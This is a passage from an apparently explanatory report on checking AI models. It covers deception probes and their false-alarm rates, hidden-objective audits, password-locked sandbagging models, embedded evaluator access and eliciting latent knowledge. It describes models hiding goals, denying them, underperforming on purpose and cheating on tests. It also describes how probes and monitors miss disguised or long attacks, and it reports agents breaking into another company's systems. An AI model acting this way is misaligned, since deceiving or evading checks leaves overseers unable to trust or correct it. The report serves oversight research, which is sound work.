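Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on AI agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to do something else as well. They compared the probes with language models that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. Like Ferrara, they measured the chance that a bad case ranks above a good one. The best probe scored 98.7% on one set of tasks and 98.0% on another, against 97.7% and 97.6% for the best language-model monitor.

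The gap was wider at a fixed rate of false alarms. For agents running on Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than the monitor when each wrongly flagged 1% of the good ones. The overall scores don't show this because they average over every threshold, including many with far too many false alarms to be useful. However, the researchers set each threshold on the same steps they used to measure detection. A verifier has to set the threshold before seeing the cases she wants to catch, so her results would probably be somewhat worse.

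These agents were following instructions to misbehave, and their actions sometimes revealed it. A harder test used two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal, although only one of them had it. With the models' reasoning removed, no reader could have told the two sets of transcripts apart by their content, but a probe separated them with a score of 99.5%.

Results varied more across all eight models that researchers had trained to have a hidden goal and deny it. The score was above 90% for five models, 81% and 83% for two others, and 63% for the last, whose hidden goal was to do badly at mathematics. Seven came from an earlier study, which had found probes ineffective on them.

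Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was right about the last model, because the model might not believe that it has the goal. The score rose to 93% when they put an example of the hidden behaviour into the conversation, which supports their explanation. When a probe disagrees with a label, either may be wrong, so researchers testing a probe need separate evidence of what the model believes.

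The eighth model promoted a fictional company, Bird Labs, but only to business customers. The probe detected 94% of its false denials to these customers, with a 2% false alarm rate. When the model spoke to free users, the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users, one that in some sense has no hidden goal. An inspector who tested the model only as a free user would have found no sign of the goal.

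### Probes in production

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use probes on commercial models, mainly to detect dangerous requests from users. Each company is both operator and verifier, and has no reason to deceive itself. The results therefore show how well probes work on real traffic, but not how well they detect a deceptive model.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe Google DeepMind's work on requests for help with cyberattacks. A request contains many tokens, and each token has its own activation vector, so a probe has to combine many totals into one. The simplest way is to average them:

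total for the request = (w·h₁ + w·h₂ + … + w·hₙ) / n

Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens fails on long requests. Suppose each token of an attack scores 5 and each ordinary token scores −1. If a request contains 100 attack tokens and 100 ordinary ones, the average is 2, and the probe flags it. With 900,000 ordinary tokens, the average is about −0.999, and the probe misses the attack. Gemini accepts requests of about a million tokens, so users can easily reach this length, for instance by including a large codebase.

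Kramár and colleagues instead used learned weights to average over each window of ten neighbouring tokens, then took the highest average. They trained the probes in the table on short requests only. The last row is for a language model that reads and judges the request.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | False alarms on long ordinary requests |
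|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, simple average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 70.48% | 47.56% | 0.5% |
| Probe with learned weights over the whole request | 9.98% | 87.88% | 2.40% | 43.39% | 0.0% |
| Probe with ten-token windows | 8.58% | 3.03% | 2.41% | 42.46% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 8.58% | 6.06% | 8.74% | 20.65% | 0.7% |

The simple probe would have looked acceptable in tests that used only short attacks. The better design largely solved the length problem, but it still missed over 40% of the attacks that another model had disguised as stories. Taking the highest result can also cause false alarms, because a longer request contains more ordinary tokens that could score high by accident. One variant that relied on the highest single tokens flagged 82% of long ordinary requests.

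Training directly on long requests also worked, but it cost 22 times as much. Probes are attractive because they add little cost, since the model computes its activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues put the cost of their probe at less than a ten-thousandth of that of a language-model judge. Using the probe for most requests and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the 8% on which the probe was least certain gave a lower error rate than either method alone, though the uncertainty in that comparison was large.

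Anthropic also combines the two methods. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 for detecting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe scores the conversation while the model is still writing, and the scores are smoothed over neighbouring tokens so a single odd token doesn't trigger an alarm. If the smoothed score is high enough, a separate language model checks the exchange, and the final decision uses a weighted sum of the two results.

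The company ran the system on real traffic for a month starting in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second check, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get around the system. They found one serious weakness, but no single method that obtained detailed answers to all eight test questions.

### Base rates

Rare violations can get lost among false alarms, as with the AI inspectors in Cankaya's scheme, and probes have the same problem. Suppose a model writes a million replies, of which 10 are deceptive, and a probe detects 95% of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones:

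true flags = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false flags = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one flag in 1,050 is correct.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000 for half the flags to be correct. To show with 95% confidence that a probe meets this rate, a tester would have to run it on about 315,000 honest replies without a false flag, and be sure that the replies were honest. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels in their dataset are wrong, which is good for training data but hundreds of times too high for this test.

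False flags are a bigger problem for agents because agents take many steps. If a probe wrongly flags 1% of steps, and the errors are independent, an honest agent that takes 100 steps has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once.

A second check helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the example, such a check, with the same error rates as the first, would leave about 9 true flags and 100 false ones. But if both detectors tend to misclassify fiction, the second will repeat many of the first one's mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found less agreement between the scores of their probe and a language-model classifier than between those of two such classifiers, which is one reason to combine a probe with a text monitor. Out of a million exchanges, their system would send about 55,000 to the second check and flag about 500. The researchers don't report how many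 of the exchanges flagged in the trial were real attempts to get help with weapons.

A much smaller share of the same probe's flags are false when an inspector asks a few chosen questions. If she asks 200 questions and the model lies in answer to half of them, the probe correctly flags 95 lies and wrongly flags one honest answer. Probes are therefore better suited to questioning a model about a particular suspicion than to searching all its traffic for rare lies.

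### What a score means

A high probe score means that an activation lies on the same side of a boundary as the examples labelled deceptive. Those labels may correlate with something else, such as fiction, and the link between score and label may break when the text changes, as it did for long requests at Google. The cases that matter most are the hardest to label, because the relevant information may exist only inside the model. There are also theoretical limits on what training can guarantee in those cases.

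Even if a probe correctly detects some information, the model may not be using it. Researchers can test this by altering the activations and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. In July 2026 Anthropic published many tests of this kind in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The paper's main tool, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in the activations for each word or word-piece in the model's vocabulary. Adding to the activations along that direction makes the model more likely to produce that word, either immediately or later in its output.

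The researchers found the directions by measuring how a small change in a middle layer affects the model's final layer. They averaged this over a thousand texts to keep the effects that hold across many contexts. Unlike a probe, the lens needs no labelled examples, because the vocabulary supplies the labels. Its main limitation is that it works best for ideas that fit in one token.

In one test, the model had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word was in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden middle step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet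 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Another test showed that information can be present in a model's activations without affecting its output. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it continued in fluent Spanish. The lens detected "Spanish" about equally often in every task, so a detector alone could not have shown which tasks used that information.

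The researchers also built something close to a probe by averaging the activations from many questions with the same hidden middle step. They split its direction into the part that the lens could describe in words and the remainder. The part in words made up only 10% to 15% of the direction (measured by variance), but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers held the part in words fixed. Most of the direction therefore had little direct effect on the answer.

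A verifier could apply this test to a deception probe. If weakening the probe's direction made a model stop lying but left its other abilities intact, she would have better reason to think the direction was involved in the lying. She would need to compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size, because any large enough change disrupts a model.

### Comparing self-reports with activations

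Researchers can also check what a model says about itself by altering its activations, as in Ferrara's test. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic's work on planting concepts, did this with 50 words. For each word, the researchers recorded the model's activations when someone asked about it, then subtracted the average for other words to get a vector for that concept. They added a scaled copy of the vector to one layer of the model while it answered a question about whether it detected an injected thought.

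Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before using the word, so that it couldn't work out the answer from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. A "yes" under these conditions is therefore fairly good evidence, though 100 trials are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 3%. A "no" is poor evidence, because the model missed most of the injections. In one failed trial with the word "ocean", it denied detecting anything but mentioned the ocean in the same answer.

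The question also warned the model that researchers might inject a thought, a warning it would not get in ordinary use. A later study, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), told the model that half the trials would contain an injected thought. When Opus 4.1 was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, its answer referred to the injected concept in just 2 of 50 trials.

In a third experiment, researchers put the unrelated word "bread" into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident, but if the "bread" vector had been in its activations beforehand, it said the word was intentional. A model's account of its intentions can therefore depend on its activations rather than being pure invention. But whoever controls the host can alter the activations, and perhaps change the account without editing the text.

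Results from the Jacobian lens may explain why self-reports cover so little. When the researchers split a concept's vector as they had split the probe, the part that the lens could put into words accounted for only about 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, but for nearly all of the model's ability to report the concept. Across the activations as a whole, the part that the lens could put into words never exceeded 10% of the variance. Anthropic says that a model prevented from using this part still interacted normally but lost its higher-order abilities. A model may therefore be unable to report much of its processing, even when it reports honestly.

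The lens can also show concepts that a model represents internally but doesn't write. Researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. It copied the sentence correctly, and the lens showed "orange" in several layers. In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had detected that it was being tested. When the researchers suppressed these words, some models behaved worse. A verifier who had read only the text of those tests would have overestimated the models' safety.

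Internal evidence can mislead too. When researchers made Sonnet 4.5 begin its reply with a claim that it had detected an injected thought, its most likely next word was "elephant", although nobody had injected anything. The lens showed that "elephant" was already active while the model was reading the question, so the report would have matched a real internal state but been wrong about its origin.

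A model's output also includes the probability it assigns to every possible next token. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the models with hidden goals whether they had responded truthfully, and compared the probabilities of "No" and "Yes". Although the models' written denials were false, this measure had a median score of 91.3% across the eight models, against 90.8% for the probe. The probes did better on the agents with secret tasks. A verifier who can't get activations should still ask for these probabilities, which reveal much less about the operator's model.

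### Who runs the probe

All these tools need access to the running model, and for most commercial models only the operator and its chosen partners have it. An outsider who receives only probe scores therefore has to trust the operator. The operator also chooses the threshold above which a score is flagged, and raising it slightly can remove flags the operator would rather not report, even if every number in the report is accurate.

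The verifier can check part of this by sending known cases to the service through an ordinary customer account and seeing whether they appear among the flags. This works fairly well for dangerous requests, because she can write them herself. It is much harder for deception, because she can't make a model genuinely lie on demand. If any case is missing from the flags, she knows something is wrong, but finding them all shows only that the probe ran on those requests.

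A developer can train a model so that probes fail on it. Probes that test well on one version may therefore fail on the next.

The verifier has stronger evidence if she runs her own probe during a rerun, or gets the scores from a TEE that has measured both the model and the probe. She needs no permission to probe an open-weight model, and Hollinsworth and colleagues have published their dataset and probes. But she still has to establish that the service runs the model she examined.

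## An audit of a model trained with a hidden objective

A deception probe is most useful to an inspector who already has a specific suspicion. An *alignment audit* is a broader search for hidden or unintended behaviour, and it may start without one. If the auditors find nothing, they normally can't tell whether the model is sound or they missed something. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic avoided this problem by deliberately giving a model a hidden objective. One group trained the model to pursue the objective without disclosing it, and four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe the experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams detected the objective.

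### Planting the objective

Developers train chatbots partly with a *reward model*, a second model that scores replies by how much people would probably like them. The scores contain systematic errors, or biases. For example, a reward model might score flattering replies too highly. The audited model's hidden objective was to exploit such biases, so it aimed for high scores whether or not its replies helped the user.

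Anthropic later rebuilt this model from the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, using the same three stages of training, and published the result. In the first stage, Anthropic trained the copy on synthetic documents describing 52 biases of reward models. These documents imitate the ordinary text that a model learns from before it becomes a chatbot, rather than conversations. Marks and colleagues had also trained the original model to resist revealing its objective, and attempts to expose the copy's objective through conversation alone failed too.

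These documents put a written description of the biases in the training data. An auditor who can search that data might find it with a few keywords, without looking at any activations. If a team has both the data and the activations, its success doesn't show that the activations alone would have been enough.

The auditors could also get the model to write outside its usual role in two ways. In *user persona sampling*, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. In *text completion*, she removes the chat format and lets the model continue raw text. A model that has learned to hide something when it answers as an assistant may reveal it when it writes as somebody else.

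### Sparse autoencoders

Another of the tools was the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), which splits an activation vector into parts that a person has some chance of interpreting. It is a small network that describes each vector as a sum of a few *features* from a long list. For an activation vector h, it computes:

f = ReLU(E·h + c)

reconstruction = D·f + d

Each number in f is the strength of one feature, and each column of D is that feature's direction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which switches those features off. Training sets E, c, D and d to make the following total as small as possible, averaged over many activations:

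|h − reconstruction|² + λ × (sum of the strengths in f)

The first part penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises a description that uses more features than it needs, and λ sets the balance between them.

Suppose the activation vector had only two numbers and the list had three features, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, with a total strength of 7. It is also 5 times the third direction alone, with a total strength of 5. Both descriptions are exact, but the second has a lower penalty.

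The features have no names at first, so researchers read the texts that activate each one most strongly and name it after what those texts have in common, often with help from another language model. Training an SAE takes no labelled examples, so an auditor can use one before she suspects anything in particular. However, the names are only interpretations, and the behaviour she is looking for may not have a feature of its own.

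### What three successes in four can establish

Marks and colleagues knew what objective they had trained into the model, so they could check whether each team's answer was right. Nobody can check an audit of a commercial model this way.

But with only four teams, three successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%, even if the teams were a random sample of equally equipped auditors. All four also investigated the same model, so their results are weak evidence about other models or other hidden objectives. The same auditors can't repeat the exercise either, because they now know the answer.

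The experiment also included no models without a hidden objective. A team that reported a hidden objective in every model it audited would have been right about this one, so the result cannot be used to estimate a false-alarm rate.

Planting the objective deliberately may have made it easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model for one narrow purpose changes a small, interpretable part of its representations. A bad tendency that developed gradually in ordinary training could be more diffuse and harder to find.

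### Auditing agents and 56 more models

AI agents can repeat an audit as often as researchers like, because each run starts without knowledge of earlier runs. In July 2025 Anthropic introduced three such agents in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, by Bricken, Wang and colleagues. The first investigates a model freely with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. The second writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies, and 88% of its tests measured what they were meant to. The third holds hundreds of conversations in parallel, and it found 7 of the 10 behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models.

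*AuditBench* provides many more targets. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They trained each behaviour into models in two ways, with documents about the behaviour or with example conversations that showed it. They then trained the models not to confess, by a weaker or a stronger method. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

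The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It could always chat with the target, and in most runs it had one additional tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. For the tools in the three rows just below chat in the table, a helper model wrote varied prompts.

| Tools | Runs that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
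| Text completion, with helper | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with helper | 51.6% |
| Summaries from another auditing agent, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The last tool adds a vector to the model's activations, meant to make it more honest. The steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on those false leads. A confession produced by altering activations is therefore weak evidence without other support.

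Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped little on average, but they did help in some cases. One document-trained model argued against AI regulation, but only when a user brought up specific laws. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. The SAE showed features for AI governance and for criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy, and it identified the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs. Text completion with the helper worked in 15 of 16. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the test cases. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which indicated the topic but not the cheating, and the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

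These results also suggest how much an audit can depend on training documents. On the document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs. A model that has read thousands of documents about its own behaviour tends to produce similar text when asked to continue a raw page, so the auditor recovers part of the training data. Tools that read or alter activations raised the success rate on the same models only from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained on example conversations, with the stronger training against confession, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The 2025 experiment also planted its objective with documents, which is a reason not to expect the same success on a model whose aims came from elsewhere.

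A run counted as a success if any one of the agent's ten final guesses was right. Every model had something to find, so the figures are detection rates with no false-alarm rate. Even in a successful run, up to nine guesses could be wrong, which would make the results hard for a regulator to act on.

### Models that underperform on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder exercise that did include innocent models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied *sandbagging*, in which a model conceals what it can do. A developer or regulator may use a model's scores on tests of dangerous skills to decide which safeguards it needs, so a model that deliberately scores low could end up with too few.

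A red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbaggers. Cedar, a 70-billion-parameter model, imitated a much weaker 8-billion-parameter model unless it was first given a password, a string of unusual symbols. When asked in one example how many musical instruments someone owned, Cedar correctly answered 11 with the password but gave a plausible, wrong count of 8 without it. The other sandbagger, Oak, did badly only at hacking challenges. Its password was an indent of two spaces in the tool descriptions instead of the usual four, which unlocked its full ability.

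The red team also gave some models harmless oddities that might look suspicious. Baobab and Oak overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched to Greek, Chinese or Arabic while reasoning. Yew was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, so it looked larger than it was.

A blue team of three or four people had access to the models' weights and 160 person-hours to investigate the models. In a second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. To win, it had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to each model that was sandbagging and no more than 50% to each model that was not. It also had to support its accusations with readable evidence.

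| Model | Truth | Blue team's estimate, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the team caught Oak, one of the two sandbaggers, but wrongly accused all three innocent models. It concluded that Cedar, the other sandbagger, was the only model fit for release. Catching Oak was partly luck, since the team's strongest suspicion (92%) was about a reasoning test on which Oak was not sandbagging. In the second phase, the team caught Cedar but missed Oak, and wrongly accused two of the three innocent models.

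The team had relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. Its deception probes, trained using Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method, correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tests, and the team's predictions would have been somewhat better if it had trusted the probes. But the double negatives also triggered them. The red team had expected this because it had seen probes give false positives on other models with the same habit.

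Training worked best. After training on a single correct answer from a test, both sandbaggers showed their full ability on that kind of test. The same training sometimes improved innocent models too, so it is more reliable for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. The blue team ran out of time before trying it on Yew or on the hacking challenges, where it would probably have corrected two of the team's three remaining errors.

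Taylor and colleagues note that ten models (including five from a practice round) and one blue team are too few to estimate error rates reliably. The red team was also not allowed to train its models specifically to defeat probes, which a dishonest developer could do. But sandbagging that a model learned by accident might be easier to catch than sandbagging that experts built in.

### What access auditors need and what they get

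The best tools in *AuditBench* require control over the raw text that goes into the model, which an ordinary chat window doesn't give, but they don't read activations. To use the best tool in the UK exercise, an auditor needs permission to train a copy of the model. An auditor negotiating with a company should therefore ask for both kinds of access, and for the training data if she can get it.

There is still no agreed standard for such access. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must use qualified independent evaluators, who should have "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't specify what that means. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the source of the treaty-grade standard in the first section, defines four levels of assurance. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) traces the paper to AVERI, an organisation that launched in January 2026 under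 Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI.

Access had begun to widen in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models in February and March. METR could also read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. METR's March test of Anthropic's internal monitoring, mentioned in the first section, took one employee three weeks. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the investigators couldn't query the model involved and left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

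In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its systems, staff and documents. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". METR wrote in October that, for experiments on unreleased models, evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions.

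Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. Anthropic has promised that evaluators can observe training and speak with staff, but in October it was still working out the details of access and reporting.

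OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes its list of resources that assessors may receive, depending on the task. The list includes *checkpoints* (saved versions of a model), source code, training data and monitoring systems. The four agreements are much narrower than the list:

| Assessor | Task | Access |
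|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A sample of that run's checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
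| Goodfire | Analysing models' internals during training | "Deep access" to models and systems |

Goodfire made the sparse autoencoders that *AuditBench* used, so its work comes closest to an inspection of activations. But the work may be less useful to an outside verifier than this suggests, because the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, TheZvi compares it to contract work.

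Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in some detail and says the access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any requests for more access. It can ask for confidential information to be removed from the report, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But Transluce takes no payment, and it will report publicly which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so readers can at least see some of the gaps in the evidence. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

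Critics objected most to the limits on talking with staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The criticism is fair if the pilots are compared with Altman's promise, though they go further than testing a finished model from outside.

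Publication has also been contentious. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that, on 5 October, OpenAI and Anthropic were both still seeking strict control over evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators.

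### Confirming that it is the deployed model

Transluce's published terms contain no method for confirming that the models it examines are the ones OpenAI's customers use. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has headings for the scope of the work, the on-site environment, disputes and publication, but none for the identity of the model. It also has a heading for "attestation", which here means a formal statement by the company, not one signed by hardware. Apollo needs such a statement, or independent confirmation, before it can publish something an employee told it.

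An embedded evaluator is in a good position to make this check. If OpenAI gave her signed reports from the servers that answer customers, she could compare the attested hash with that of the checkpoint she tested. But Transluce will work on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides, so even a hash that Transluce's staff computed themselves would pass through OpenAI's machines.

Without such a check, Transluce could send the same prompts to a released model through an ordinary customer account and compare the answers. Large differences would be a reason to ask questions, but similar answers would be weaker evidence that the models are the same, because the prompts might not trigger a hidden condition like Oak's indentation. The pilot also lasts only six weeks, and OpenAI can change the model afterwards.

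## Two theoretical limits on reading a learned model

A verifier who has an accurate copy of every weight and activation, and knows that they belong to the model that serves customers, still has to work out what the numbers mean. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) have published two theoretical arguments that this step could fail. One concerns training a system to report what a model knows, and the other concerns a model that someone has rigged to misbehave on a secret input.

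### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI controls the vault's machinery, and the owner watches the room through a camera. Part of the AI is a *predictor*, a model trained to predict what the camera will show next, given its view so far and a proposed series of actions. The AI searches through many possible series of actions and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

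Some of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. Such a plan might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would show a safe diamond, so people would approve the plan. But the predictor could hardly get the video right without somehow representing the theft and the picture. The information the owner needs would then be in the predictor's activations but not in its output. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on adding sensors faster than the AI finds ways around them.

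*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proposes training a second component, the *reporter*, which takes the predictor's activations and a question such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" and answers the question. The probes described earlier are very simple reporters that each answer one question. It is difficult to train a reporter to answer honestly when nobody can check the answer.

### Two reporters with the same training score

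People can label only the situations they understand, so the obvious approach is to train the reporter on those and hope that it also answers honestly in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* finds the activations that represent the diamond's location and states that location in words. The *human simulator* extracts only the actions and the predicted video, then works out what a person who saw them would believe.

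| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Can people label it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it out in full view | No | No | Yes |
| A thief swaps it for an obvious fake | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video perfectly | No | Yes | No |

Training adjusts a reporter to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how far its answers are from the labels. In the first three rows, both reporters match every label, so both have the lowest possible loss. More examples of the same kind would not change this. Something other than the loss, such as which reporter is easier for the network to learn, must determine which one training produces. If the people who write the labels are sometimes fooled, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes.

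Testing the finished reporter on new questions has the same weakness. The verifier can grade only the answers she can check, and the two reporters give the same answers in those cases.

### Remedies and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test each remedy by looking for any possible predictor, however unlikely, on which it would fail. They set this standard because a method that works on today's AI might stop working, with little warning, once AI systems understand much more than people do.

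The first group of remedies is meant to produce better labels. A person could operate the vault herself, try to fool observers, and then label what she did. If she exploited a software flaw that the observers didn't think of, a reporter that copies the observers would answer wrongly. But a reporter could imitate an ideally careful person who checks for every flaw that people know about. This reporter would get all the training examples right and still miss an attack based on physics that nobody has discovered.

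AI assistants could extend what people know by helping them do science, but training a network to predict a phenomenon may be much cheaper than explaining that phenomenon. Christiano and colleagues compare a future system that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why they fold that way. If the explanations cost far more than the predictor, developers may not pay for them.

A more speculative remedy is to search directly for the change in people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. The picture that predicts best might not contain the things people care about. If it described only atoms, for example, someone would have to work out which arrangements of atoms are diamonds. Christiano and colleagues call the task of matching the model's concepts to human ones *ontology identification*.

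The other group of remedies leaves the labels alone and adds a penalty to the loss:

total = loss on the answers + penalty

Since the two reporters have equal loss, training should favour the one with the smaller penalty. Each penalty below has a counterexample.

| Penalise a reporter for | Why this should favour the direct translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Being complex | The human simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning | Translating from a very large predictor could be even more complex |
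| Using a lot of computation | The translator can reuse work the predictor has already done | Simulating people may be cheap on the training examples |
| Reading late stages of the predictor's calculation | The predictor works out where the diamond is before it works out the video | It may establish that people will be fooled before it establishes whether the theft happens |
| Working with many different predictors | The simulator needs only the actions and video, so it works with almost any predictor | The simulator can include a check that makes it fail on all predictors but one |
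| Giving inconsistent answers in similar cases | The simulator reports tampering only when people could see it | The simulator can learn to keep its answers consistent |

These counterexamples vary in strength. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that, on some set of training examples, honest translation takes less computation than any alternative. They also had not proved the problem unsolvable. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

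The argument also depends on what it means for a model to "know" something, which Christiano and colleagues don't formally define. They consider only blatant cases, such as a predictor that predicts the video correctly only because it has represented the theft. In a real model, a verifier might have trouble establishing even that a prediction depends on such a representation.

### Progress since 2021

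Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) that handled all the counterexamples described so far. The center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the judges evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. A proposal could win just by forcing the judges to come up with a new counterexample, so the prizes are evidence of new ideas but not of a solution.

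Experiments have mostly addressed the easier question of whether current models contain knowledge they don't express. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) looked for such knowledge without labelled answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises this line of work as finding directions in the activations that recover information about what is true. Doing without human labels removes one reason for a reporter to copy human mistakes. But a language model learns from human-written text, so it probably also represents what people believe. A simple probe could detect those beliefs instead of the truth, and the two would be hard to tell apart wherever people are right.

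*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes two possibilities for a model that can answer as either a truthful or an untruthful character. The truthful character's knowledge might always be readable, so a probe could recover the truth even while the model gives a false answer. Or that knowledge might be present only when the model answers as the truthful character, so the activations behind a false answer would not contain the true one. The Bird Labs model described earlier may be an example of the second, since a probe caught its false denials to business customers but almost none of those to free users.

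*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality and telling it which kind it faces. In use, the model would be told to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This might work, but it relies on the model extrapolating correctly from real evaluators to an ideal one that doesn't exist, much as the original approach relied on extrapolating from easy questions to hard ones.

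### A game between an attacker and a defender

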